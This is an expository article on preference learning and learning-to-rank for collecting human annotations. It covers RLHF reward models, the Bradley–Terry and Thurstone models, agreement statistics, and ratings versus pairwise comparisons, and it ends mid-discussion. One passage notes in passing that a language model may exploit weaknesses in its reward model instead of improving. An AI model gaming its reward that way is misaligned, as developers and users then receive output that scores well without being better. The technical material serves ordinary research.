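# Preference learning and learning-to-rank methods for collecting high-quality human annotations

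## What human annotations are for and what makes them good

Human annotation in machine learning means judging items so that a system can learn from the judgments, or so that its makers can measure how well it performs. An item may be a chatbot's answer, a school essay or a search result. The rater, who may be a paid worker, an expert or an ordinary user, either rates each item on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5, or picks the better of two items. Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that builds predictive models from such judgments. Learning-to-rank is a related family of methods, developed mainly for search engines, for training a model to put items in order.

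Preference learning and learning-to-rank both matter for annotation because human judgments cost a lot and often conflict. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on training language models, Lambert puts a typical contract for human data at about $500,000 and says that buyers throw away much of the first batches. Very few developers publish their human preference data along with the method they used to collect it, so outsiders can seldom check the data's quality.

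### From one choice to a trained model

A language model trained only on large amounts of text is good at continuing text but much less good at doing what a user asks. Developers correct this with further training, usually reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), researchers first used human comparisons to train agents that learn by trial and reward, then applied the idea to translation and summarization, and later to general-purpose language models. Comparisons suit this training because judging text is easier than writing it. For example, many people who couldn't write a good poem can still say which of two poems they prefer.

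Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgments of many language models. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers only "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and advises the user to check a current source. If a rater picks the longer answer, the developer has the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but not the reason for the choice. The rater may have known that Zuma had left office in 2018, liked the full sentences or the cautious tone, or assumed that a longer answer took more effort.

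One choice teaches a model very little, so developers collect thousands and train a reward model on them. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. This number estimates the answer's latent score, an unobserved quantity that is assumed to explain people's choices. Training pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's, usually under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one answer depends on the difference between the two scores. The reward model can then score answers that nobody has read.

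Next, the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point. Without it, Liu and colleagues explain, the language model may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. Finally, other raters compare the new model's answers with an older model's.

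*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of this pipeline that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of today's chatbots. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. To speed up the work, each contractor ranked four to nine answers to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model's training data covered about 33,000 prompts. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Raters who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

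Human judgments are therefore used twice, first to set the training target and then to measure whether the model has met it. If the raters at both stages favour confident prose over correct prose, training will instil that fault in the model, and the fault will be scored as an improvement in the evaluation.

Judgments can also affect models outside the project that paid for them. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for this stage of training, collects no new human labels. It uses an existing open reward model and the prompts from a public dataset, and discards the dataset's preference labels. Any mistake in such a reward model passes to every language model trained against it.

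### The two fields

Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier, in *Preference Learning*, describe the general task as using items with known preferences to learn a function that predicts preferences for new items, or for the same items in a new setting. They divide ranking problems into three types.

In label ranking, the options are fixed and the model orders them for each case. For example, a travel site might order the same few types of holiday apartment differently for each customer, based on age and family size. In instance ranking, the training items have ordered grades, as when reviewers mark conference papers reject, weak reject, weak accept or accept, and the model must order new papers. In object ranking, the training data contains only comparisons between items, not grades, and the model learns to order new sets of items. A comparison might come from a user clicking one search result and skipping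 its neighbour. Reward modelling most resembles object ranking, with the prompt as context.

Learning-to-rank began with a more specific problem, document search, which *A Short Introduction to Learning to Rank* (Li, 2011) uses as its example. Human judges take the standpoint of an average user and grade each page for a given query on five levels, from "perfect" to "bad". For the query "Microsoft", the company's home page is perfect and the Wikipedia article about it is excellent. If several judges grade the same page, a majority vote can settle the grade. The model learns a function that scores each query–page pair, and sorting the pages by score produces the ranking.

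Tie-Yan Liu, in *Learning to Rank for Information Retrieval*, sorts the algorithms into pointwise, pairwise and listwise approaches. What distinguishes them is the loss, the measure of error that training tries to shrink:

- A pointwise loss looks at one item at a time. It might be the squared gap between the model's score *f(x)* and the human grade *y*, that is, (*f(x)* − *y*)².
- A pairwise loss takes two items with different grades and penalizes the model when the worse item scores higher. Only the difference between the scores counts.
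- A listwise loss judges the whole ordering, typically through a measure called NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain). An item with grade *y* contributes 2^*y* − 1, divided by log₂(1 + its position), and the total is then divided by that of a perfect ordering. Suppose a list opens with a grade-2 page although a grade-3 page was available. The first position earns 3 where 7 was possible, so NDCG there is 0.43. Mistakes near the top cost the most.

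These names describe how the model trains, and the raters may have done a quite different task. For example, an engineer can turn 1-to-5 ratings into pairs and apply a pairwise loss to them. The standard reward model is a pairwise ranker that ranks answers to a prompt, much as a search engine ranks pages for a query.

### Good for what?

Whether a set of judgments is good depends on what it is for, which developers rarely spell out. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may supply evidence about a fact, such as whether an answer is true or what a community finds offensive. Or they may have some authority, as a representative sample of the public, to settle how the system should behave. A 60 to 40 split over whether a joke is too crude may be what the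 developer needed to learn, whereas a split over who is president of South Africa means that some raters are wrong.

Reliability and validity matter in every case. Reliability is the degree to which collecting the judgments again would give the same result. Validity is the degree to which the judgments measure what the designers want to measure.

The direct test of reliability is to ask the same people the same questions again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and favoured the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one answer "much" better and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly" better, which is not far above the 50% expected by chance. The sample is small, but it shows that people can be inconsistent with their own earlier answers even when they are only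 reporting their own preferences.

Validity is harder to test, because a rater can be consistent about the wrong thing. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the word "helpful", which one rater may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. Asking them again a week later might not reveal the difference, because each could repeat their own earlier answers. The InstructGPT team noted a related problem, that its raters had to guess what users wanted because they had not written the prompts themselves.

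It helps to keep three things apart that all look like "noise" or "consensus" in a spreadsheet.

Random error varies from judgment to judgment, for example because a rater makes a slip, skims a paragraph or is tired. The same rater might well answer differently on another day, and averaging over many judgments removes most of the error. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that disagreement is mainly random when raters understand the criterion in the same way, hold stable views and use an interface that does not distort those views.

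Real disagreement between raters persists when they judge the same answers again. For example, one rater may prefer a two-line answer while another prefers one that includes the background. Averaging their judgments gives a precise estimate of a compromise that may suit neither. Raters who read the instructions differently can produce the same pattern, so persistent disagreement may instead mean that the question needs to be clearer.

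Shared error occurs when most raters err in the same direction, such as by believing a false statement because it is fluently written. These raters agree with each other and with their own earlier answers. Adding similar raters only makes the wrong answer look more certain, so exposing the error requires an outside standard, such as a checked fact or a better-informed judge.

### Measuring agreement

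Most projects report an agreement statistic. The simplest is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. InstructGPT's training raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. Higher agreement therefore doesn't necessarily mean the raters were more carefully chosen.

Raw agreement can mislead when one answer is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement to expect from two raters who labelled independently, each using the labels as often as they actually did, then

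κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On one question in *PairPref* (2026), a test of how chatbots use remembered preferences, two annotators agreed 97.75% of the time, but kappa was −0.010 because nearly every label was the same and chance alone would produce 97.77% agreement. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), two graders, one of them a language model, agreed on only 87.0% of 784 answers, but kappa was 0.780 because chance would produce only about 41% agreement.

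Kendall's W measures how closely several raters agree when they rank the same items, from 0 for no overall agreement to 1 for identical rankings. *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025) uses it to check the consensus among four experienced annotators before using that consensus as a reference. Split-half correlation checks the final scores. Researchers randomly divide the raters into two groups, score every item separately from each group's judgments, and correlate the two sets of scores. A high correlation means that new, similar raters would probably produce a similar order.

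Suppose two raters compare many pairs of answers, where each pair has a correct choice. Each rater picks the left-hand answer half the time, and they agree on 80% of pairs. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6.

How often is each rater wrong? Suppose first that their errors are independent and equally frequent, at rate *e*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

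(1 − *e*)² + *e*² = 0.8, which gives *e* ≈ 0.11.

(The equation's other solution, 0.89, would mean each rater is wrong 89% of the time.) Both raters are wrong on only about 1.3% of pairs. Taking a majority vote reduces the error rate to about 3.5% with three such raters and about 1.2% with five.

If the raters' errors are not independent, 80% agreement means their average error rate is at least 10%, but it gives no useful upper bound. Exactly one rater is wrong on each of the 20% of pairs where they differ, which adds 10 percentage points to their average error rate. On the other 80%, they could both be right or both be wrong. If they are both wrong on 30% of all pairs, their average error rate is 40%, yet agreement is still 80% and kappa can still be 0.6. Adding a hundred more raters who make the same mistakes would not correct that 30%.

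The same arithmetic helps interpret a reward model's accuracy. If InstructGPT's raters, who agreed 72.6% of the time, disagreed only because of independent errors on two-way choices, each rater would err on about 16% of pairs, and a flawless reward model would match only about 84% of individual labels. The actual reward models matched 72.4% for raters in their training data and 69.6% for raters outside it. Label errors probably explain some of the shortfall from 100%, though the 84% estimate depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent.

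### The decisions that remain

Anyone who commissions annotations has four decisions to make, and preference learning and learning-to-rank inform all of them.

The first is what to ask. Even the choice to allow ties matters. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people judged 120 pairs of answers and agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa for any number of raters) of 0.47. But in 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked an answer. When two raters both picked an answer, their kappa averaged 0.68. The wording of the criterion matters too. InstructGPT's raters prioritized helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

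A hundred answers make 4,950 possible pairs, and the outcomes of many of those comparisons are easy to predict. Active selection uses the judgments collected so far to choose the next comparison, and tries to spend the annotation budget on judgments that would change the result.

Anyone collecting annotations must also decide which raters to trust. The study with the 120 pairs started with six raters and excluded one who agreed less with the rest. That makes sense if the rater was careless, but it loses information if they had noticed something the others missed. Ghafouri and colleagues instead checked whether each rater was self-consistent. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

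The last decision is how to combine the answers. A majority vote gives a 3–2 split and a unanimous 5–0 vote the same label. Coyne thinks this can be reasonable when raters stand in for the designers or report on a fact, but that an estimate of what a community thinks should keep the proportions.

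## How choices are turned into scores

Statistical models of choice give every item a latent score, and the gap between two items' scores determines the predicted probability that a rater picks one over the other. The scores are fitted to all the comparisons together, so A's win over B and B's win over C help place A against C. A majority vote can't do this because it considers each pair separately.

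### From noisy impressions to probabilities

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. He supposed that each specimen makes an impression on the observer that varies from one occasion to the next, and that the observer picks the specimen that makes the stronger impression at that moment. A slightly worse specimen will therefore win some of the time, and it will win more often the closer the two are in quality.

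In symbols, item *i* makes an impression sᵢ + eᵢ, where sᵢ is its latent score and eᵢ is random noise. Item *i* beats item *j* when sᵢ + eᵢ is larger than sⱼ + eⱼ, so

P(i beats j) = P(eⱼ − eᵢ < sᵢ − sⱼ).

The simplest version of Thurstone's model, Case V, assumes that every item has independent, normally distributed noise with the same standard deviation, σ. The difference between two items' noise then has a standard deviation of 1.414σ. If one item beats another 70% of the time, its score is 0.74σ higher, because 70% of a normal distribution lies below 0.52 standard deviations above the mean, and 0.52 × 1.414 = 0.74.

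The Bradley–Terry model follows if the noise instead has a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the chance of a value below *x* is exp(−e^(−x)). Item *i* wins when its impression takes some value *x* and item *j*'s impression falls below *x*. Adding up over all values of *x*, and writing *u* for e^(−x), gives

P(i beats j) = ∫₀^∞ exp(sᵢ) · exp(−u · (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ))) du = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ)).

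Dividing top and bottom by exp(sᵢ) produces the usual form:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))).

A gap of 0 means a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 2 means 88%.

Several people found this formula independently. Ernst Zermelo proposed it in 1929 for chess tournaments, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented their version in 1952, according to the statistician Bradley's *Paired Comparisons* (1982). Bradley's interest came from taste tests. He reports that Thurstone's model and the Bradley–Terry model give very similar results in practice, and he prefers Bradley–Terry mainly because statisticians have extended it in more ways.

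The noise can also come from differences between raters. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the same formula by assuming that each rater has a fixed personal bias towards or against each answer, so that chance enters only through which rater gets the question. A 70–30 split could therefore mean that every rater leans slightly towards A, or that 70% of them firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B. If each rater judges the pair only once, the split alone can't show which. Thurstone, wary of the same problem, thought it safe to pool a group's judgments as long as the group was not "split in some curious way" over particular features of the specimens.

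The scores also don't measure correctness. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, Thurstone points out that the proportions in his model measure how many judgments are similar, not how many are correct. If most raters are fooled by the same fluent but false answer, its score goes up.

### A worked example

Suppose raters compare each pair of three answers, A, B and C, ten times. A beats B 7 to 3, B beats C 7 to 3, and A beats C 8 to 2. Maximum-likelihood estimation finds the scores that make these results most probable. In the Bradley–Terry model, these are the scores for which each answer's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

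A won 15 of its 20 comparisons, B won 10 and C won 5. Put B's score at 0. The results are symmetrical, so A's score is some number *s* and C's is −*s*. A's expected wins must add up to 15:

10 / (1 + exp(−s)) + 10 / (1 + exp(−2s)) = 15.

The solution is *s* ≈ 0.76, so the scores are 0.76, 0 and −0.76.

| Pair | Observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 70% | 68% |
| B beats C | 70% | 68% |
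| A beats C | 80% | 82% |

The predictions don't match the observed rates exactly because one set of scores has to fit all three win rates. A 70% win rate corresponds to a gap of 0.85. Two such gaps add up to 1.69, at which A would beat C 84% of the time. The raters chose A only 80% of the time, so the best fit makes the gaps between neighbours slightly smaller.

With more items there is no such shortcut, so software repeats a small calculation. It gives each item a strength πᵢ = exp(sᵢ), so that the chance of *i* beating *j* is πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). All strengths start equal. In each round, the software adds up 1 / (πᵢ + πⱼ) over all of an item's comparisons and divides the item's number of wins by that sum to get its new strength. It then rescales the strengths to add up to 1. In this example the strengths start at 0.33 each, move to 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, then to 0.55, 0.31 and 0.14, and settle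 at 0.59, 0.28 and 0.13. Bradley says about ten rounds typically give four-decimal accuracy.

Thirty comparisons give only rough estimates of the scores. The standard large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 2.7 for the gap between A and C, and about −0.4 to 1.9 for the gap between A and B. The data therefore supports ranking A above C but leaves open whether A is better than B.

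### The zero point and the links between items

Adding 5 to all three scores would not change the predictions, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. The zero point is therefore a convention. Thurstone set one specimen's score to zero, and Bradley made the strengths add up to 1.

Raters normally compare answers to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding the same amount to the scores of all the answers to one prompt leaves every such preference probability unchanged. So if a reward model gives a poem 3 and an answer about tax 1, the comparisons it learned from contain no direct evidence that the poem is better. Liu and colleagues advise either fixing the zero point by some rule or reading the scores only as comparisons.

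The comparisons must also link all the items. If raters compare A only with B, and C only with D, the data can't show how A and B rank against C and D. The links can be indirect. Bradley describes a taste test of four versions of a product in which none of the 372 comparisons was between versions 3 and 4. Tasters had compared both with versions 1 and 2, so the model could still estimate their strengths, at 0.23 and 0.14. These estimates imply that tasters would prefer version 3 to version 4 about 62% of the time.

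Even when items are linked, one-sided results can leave some scores without a finite estimate. When an item wins all its comparisons, raising its score always improves the fit, so its estimate grows without limit. The same happens when every item in one group always beats every item in another. A common remedy is to add a penalty that pulls scores towards each other. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) describes software with a penalty that guarantees finite estimates. Bradley discusses a Bayesian version, which represents the experimenter's prior beliefs as the results of imaginary comparisons. With either method, the size of an unbeaten item's lead depends partly on the penalty or prior.

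### Ranked lists and ties

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices, in which the rater picks the best item, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each step, an item's chance of being picked is its strength divided by the total strength of the items still available.

In the worked example, A comes first with probability 0.59, and B then beats C with probability 0.68. The probability of the ranking A, B, C is the product of these two numbers, 0.40, while the probability of the reverse ranking is 0.04.

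The model satisfies Luce's choice axiom, which Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 and which holds that the odds of choosing one item over another don't depend on which other items are available. In *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, Yellott (1977) showed that several kinds of noise in Thurstone's model give the Bradley–Terry formula for pairs, but only Gumbel noise satisfies the axiom when people also choose among three items.

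Yellott found a more intuitive condition that leads to the same result. Suppose someone is offered a cup of coffee, a cup of tea or a glass of milk, and is then offered ten identical servings of each. The chance that the person takes coffee should presumably stay the same. Among models of Thurstone's type, only the one with Gumbel noise guarantees this.

Raters also sometimes find two items equally good. Davidson's model of 1970 adds one parameter, ν, for how readily raters call a tie:

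P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ)),

P(tie) = ν√(πᵢπⱼ) / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ)).

If ν is 1, two equally strong items tie a third of the time. With the scores from the worked example, A would beat B 46% of the time, tie 32% and lose 22%. Ties fall to 28% against C, whose score is further from A's. Allowing ties does not change the ratio of A's wins to its losses, so the scores mean the same as they do without ties.

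In an earlier model by Rao and Kupper, raters instead state a preference only when the difference between their impressions of the two options exceeds a threshold. Bradley found that the two models give very similar results and left the choice to taste. *Modelling rankings in R* (2018) builds on Davidson's idea to handle rankings that contain ties. It treats a tied group as one option, whose strength is the geometric mean of its members' strengths multiplied by a parameter for how common ties of that size are.

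### The same formulas as training losses

In the worked example each item had its own score. A search engine can't work that way, because it must rank pages that nobody has judged. RankNet, which Microsoft researchers published in 2005, replaces the separate scores with a neural network *f* that computes a score from an item's features. If a rater prefers item *i* to item *j*, the loss is

−log P(i beats j) = log(1 + exp(−(f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)))).

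The sum of these losses is the negative Bradley–Terry log-likelihood, so the network that minimizes it makes the raters' choices most probable. The loss is 0.38 if the preferred item's score is 0.76 higher than the other item's, and 1.14 if it is 0.76 lower. Training adjusts the two scores more strongly in the second case.

The usual reward-model loss is the same formula, with a prompt and an answer as the input. Liu and colleagues note that if *f* is a weighted sum of features, training amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features.

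ListMLE, a listwise method from 2008, uses the negative log of the probability that Plackett–Luce assigns to the correct ranking as its loss. For four answers, this loss has three terms, one each for choosing the best answer from all four, the second-best from the remaining three, and the third-best from the last two. Splitting the same ranking into pairs gives six Bradley–Terry terms, which the pairwise loss treats as independent judgments although they came from a single one.

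Learned scores are also useful when each answer has been compared only a few times. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public chatbot arena, where 130 language models had played more than 1.7 million matches, about 26,000 each. With that many matches, fitting a separate score to each model works well. Reward-model data typically compares each answer just once, so separate scores would tell us almost nothing, because every winner's score would rise to infinity and every loser's would sink. A shared function can learn from all the pairs at once, because answers to different prompts have features in common. This sharing can also spread errors across prompts. If long answers tend to win, the function may score any long answer highly, including for prompts where raters would have wanted a short one.

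A good fit to people's choices doesn't guarantee that the language model will rank answers correctly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) applies the same loss directly to the language model, without a separate reward model. An answer's score is then a constant β times the log of the ratio of its current probability to its probability when DPO training began. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), Chen, Malladi and colleagues measured how often models trained with DPO or RLHF gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. On common preference datasets, most open models of the time did so for fewer than 60% of pairs.

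The starting model is part of the explanation. Suppose 70% of raters prefer an answer and β is 0.1. By Chen and colleagues' formula, perfect training multiplies the odds of that answer against its rival by (0.7 / 0.3)^10, or about 4,800. If the starting model gave the rival 10,000 times the probability, the rival still ranks higher after training. This doesn't explain the whole shortfall. On one dataset, four models ranked 40–54% of pairs correctly, depending on the model and on whether the researchers adjusted for length. Perfect training would have reached 73–99% at a middling value of β. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, partly because a long answer can have a low probability just because of its length.

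### Where the assumptions fail

Thurstone's *The Measurement of Psychological Value* postulates that a measurement describes only one attribute of an object. Raters comparing chatbot answers, however, may weigh several attributes, and some differences are much easier to see than others.

Suppose raters are evenly split between answer X, which explains a concept through an analogy, and answer Y, which uses a numerical example. A third answer is a copy of X with one typo. Raters prefer X to the copy 95% of the time, because the typo is the only difference. The typo hardly matters when the copy is compared with Y, so the copy still wins about half the time. No set of scores can reproduce these results, because the 95% preference requires a gap of 2.9 between X and its copy, while the even splits require both to score about the same as Y.

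In Bradley's experience with food and consumer tests, the model usually fit well. When it didn't, he often found that one item had a characteristic the others lacked. The model might also fit poorly when only one answer in a set refuses the request, or only one has a table.

**Transitivity.** Suppose A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time. There are three versions of what should follow for A against C:

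- Weak stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least half the time.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as the smaller of the other two rates.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as the larger of them.

The Bradley–Terry model always satisfies the strong version, because the gaps between scores add up. In the typo example, X beats its copy 95% of the time and the copy beats Y half the time, but X also beats Y only half the time, so the example satisfies only the weak and moderate versions.

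A cycle violates all three. For example, a rater might compare answers A, B and C on accuracy, brevity and tone, and pick whichever answer in a pair is better on two of the three. The order from best to worst is A, B, C on accuracy; B, C, A on brevity; and C, A, B on tone. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If each of these wins happens 8 times out of 10, every answer wins 10 of its 20 comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model therefore gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, although raters have a clear preference in each.

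We can catch this by multiplying the win rates around the loop in one direction, then in the other, and comparing the two products. Under the Bradley–Terry model they must be equal. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) identifies this condition, known as Luce's product rule, as the classical basis of the model for two-way choices. The products are 0.512 and 0.008 for the cycle. For the worked example they are 0.098 and 0.072, a difference well within what chance would produce with ten comparisons per pair. The check needs several judgments of the same pairs, which most reward-model datasets lack.

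**Independence from irrelevant alternatives** is another name for Luce's claim that the odds between two items don't depend on the other options. In *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (2014), Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer adapt a counterexample that the economist Gérard Debreu published in 1960. A traveller picks a bus over a train 60% of the time, whatever the bus's colour. If offered three buses of different colours and a train, the traveller might still take the train 40% of the time and each bus 20%. But under Luce's axiom, each bus must stay 1.5 times as likely as the train, so the traveller would take the train only about 18% of the time.

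The same could happen when raters pick the best of four answers and three are near-copies. Raters who prefer that kind of answer split their choices among the copies, so the fourth answer is chosen more often than its pairwise results would suggest. Two-way comparisons avoid this problem because the rater never sees a third answer.

Thurstone's full model lets each item have its own amount of noise, since raters' impressions vary more for an ambiguous item than for a clear one. Case V and Bradley–Terry assume the same amount of noise for every item, and they also treat all raters as equally reliable.

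Suppose careful raters prefer A to B 90% of the time and C to B 75% of the time, so A should rank above C. If raters who answer at random supply three quarters of the judgments on A and B, A's win rate falls to 60%, and the model ranks C above A. Spreading these raters evenly over the pairs would mostly just shrink the gaps between scores. Other models give each rater a separate reliability parameter, but estimating it requires enough judgments from each person.

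### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need to get these probabilities right. If a developer generates 500 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, only the order of the scores matters. The developer would keep the same answer if every score were doubled or the top of the scale were stretched. They therefore propose order consistency as the goal, meaning that the truly better of two answers should always get the higher score.

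When a reward model is used to pick the best of several answers, only the order of the scores matters. But reinforcement learning usually maximizes the average score, which also depends on the spacing between scores. Suppose three answers score 0, 1 and 2. A model that always gives the middle answer averages 1, and so does a model that gives the worst and the best equally often. If the top score were 10 instead, the order would be the same, but the second model would average 5 while the first still averaged 1.

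If only the order matters, simpler training methods are available. Sun and colleagues label each winning answer 1 and each losing answer 0, ignore which answers were paired, and train an ordinary classifier to predict the label. They use the classifier's log-odds as the score. This method discards some information, because an answer that lost to an excellent rival gets the same 0 as one that lost to a poor rival.

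They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 training runs, using six language models and two datasets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. Existing reward models took the place of human raters, and their scores counted as the truth. The researchers then added errors to between 5% and 38% of the labels, with errors more likely when two answers had similar scores. They used each trained reward model to pick the best of 500 answers. The Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. With more errors, the classifiers lost less performance and generally did better. By the estimate in the previous section, InstructGPT's raters might each err on about 16% of pairs, which would put real annotation in the range where the classifiers did well. But human errors may follow a different pattern from the simulated ones, particularly when raters share a misconception.

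The same researchers also questioned comparing only answers to the same prompt. A model's two answers to the same prompt are often about equally good, so raters make many mistakes. Under one set of assumptions about scores and raters, only 67.5% of such labels would be correct, and quadrupling the variance of the scores would raise this to 77.8%. Pairing answers to different prompts widens the typical gap in quality, and in the experiments it produced better reward models. The benefit was greatest when the two answers to a prompt were close in quality, as when the researchers took the middle two of ten. It mostly disappeared when they paired the best of ten with the worst.

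The drawback of comparing items with a wider gap in quality is that the result reveals little about the size of the gap. Sun and colleagues' own theoretical result for neural Bradley–Terry models supports using pairs that are fairly close in quality, because small errors in a probability near 0 or 1 become large errors in the score.

Comparing answers across prompts is also much easier for a reward model than for a person. The simulated raters had a score for every answer, so they could always rank a poem against an explanation of tax law. If those scores came from comparisons within prompts, the gap between the poem's score and the tax answer's was partly arbitrary. A human rater would have to decide what "better" means for answers to different prompts, and might favour the answer to the more interesting one.

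## Comparing two answers versus rating each one

Rating each answer from 1 to 5 produces scores directly, so it looks simpler than collecting comparisons and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to them. Developers who collect comparisons instead rely on four claims: people use rating scales too differently for their scores to be combined; comparing is easier and faster; people make fewer errors when they compare, enough to make up for how little information each choice gives; and training needs only the order of the answers, not scores on a scale. How well these claims hold up depends on the task.

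### Lenient and strict raters

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 specialists in Chinese painting to judge 150 works: 50 flower-and-bird paintings, 50 landscapes and 50 figure paintings. Five specialists judged each category, rating every painting from 1 to 5 on brush technique, coloration, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. Before starting, they studied reference paintings that illustrated each score, and they could look back at these while rating.

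They still used the scale very differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were 1s or 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. Some of this spread may be because the three panels judged different paintings.

Differences in leniency distort results most when different people rate different items. Suppose a strict rater gives a good answer 3 and a lenient rater gives a worse answer 4, so the worse answer ranks higher. If both people had rated both answers, the strict one might have given 3 and 2 and the lenient one 5 and 4, and the better answer would have had the higher average.

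A project can therefore solve much of the problem without comparisons by having every rater judge every item. It can also rescale each person's ratings to the same average and spread, though this assumes that everyone saw items of similar quality. Neither method can recover distinctions that a rater never made. If someone gives almost every painting a 1 or a 5, they have sorted the paintings into two groups, and rescaling can't rank the paintings within each group.

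Comparisons avoid leniency because raters don't give scores, but raters have other habits that can affect the results. When the same specialists compared paintings, one never called a tie and another called one for 25.7% of pairs. They chose painting A over painting B in 52.8% to 70.0% of pairs, depending on the specialist, possibly because some favoured one side of the screen.

### Is comparing easier and faster?

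In *Here or There*, Carterette, Bennett and colleagues (2008) proposed that people who judge search results would find it easier to say which of two pages is more relevant to a query than to grade each page, and their study with assessors supported this.

Two small timing studies from 2026, from one group at the Rochester Institute of Technology, suggest that the time saved by comparing varies a lot. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (Bethi, Jhade and colleagues, 2026), seven participants rated ten paintings and made ten comparisons. The researchers dropped two participants for giving constant answers. The other five averaged 27.3 seconds per rating and 10.7 seconds per comparison. The saving was larger for paintings of recognizable scenes (29.2 against 7.5 seconds) than for abstract ones (25.3 against 13.9). However, the correlation between raters was about 30% lower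 for comparisons, so some of the speed may have come from choosing less carefully.

In the second study, *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eight people how well captions described images. They recorded 10.2 seconds per rating and about 9.5 seconds per comparison, which they did not consider a significant advantage. When the comparison involved two different images, three of the eight people were slower at comparing than at rating. The researchers' explanation is that reading takes up much of the time, and a comparison involves two captions. Reading probably matters even more for chatbot answers, which are usually much longer than captions and can't be compared at a glance, as two paintings can.

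Annotation time also depends on how many comparisons the project needs. If a developer only wants to know which of two answers is better, one comparison replaces two ratings, which takes 9.5 seconds instead of 20 at the speeds in the caption study. This is usually the case in reward modelling, where most answers appear in just one comparison.

Scoring a fixed set of items is different because comparisons must pair each item with several others. In the time one rating takes, a person could make about 2.5 comparisons at the art study's speeds, but only 1.1 at the caption study's. Zhao and colleagues collected far more, about 12 comparisons per rating. For each quality, every specialist made 612 comparisons and 50 ratings. In total, the 15 specialists spent about 108 hours comparing and about 7 hours rating.

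The researchers could probably have managed with fewer comparisons. When they varied the number, using an AI model's comparisons as a stand-in for the specialists', the ranking almost stopped changing well before 612. Carterette and colleagues likewise found that assessors don't have to compare every pair of pages if the evaluators choose the pairs well and infer some of the other results.

### Does less error make up for less information?

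A rating from 0 to 100 can take 101 values, while a comparison can take only two. Researchers can turn two ratings into a comparison by checking which is higher, but they can't recover the ratings from a single comparison.

Processing data can't add information about what the data measures. This is the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Comparisons derived from ratings therefore can't be more informative than the ratings themselves, which seems to settle the matter in favour of ratings.

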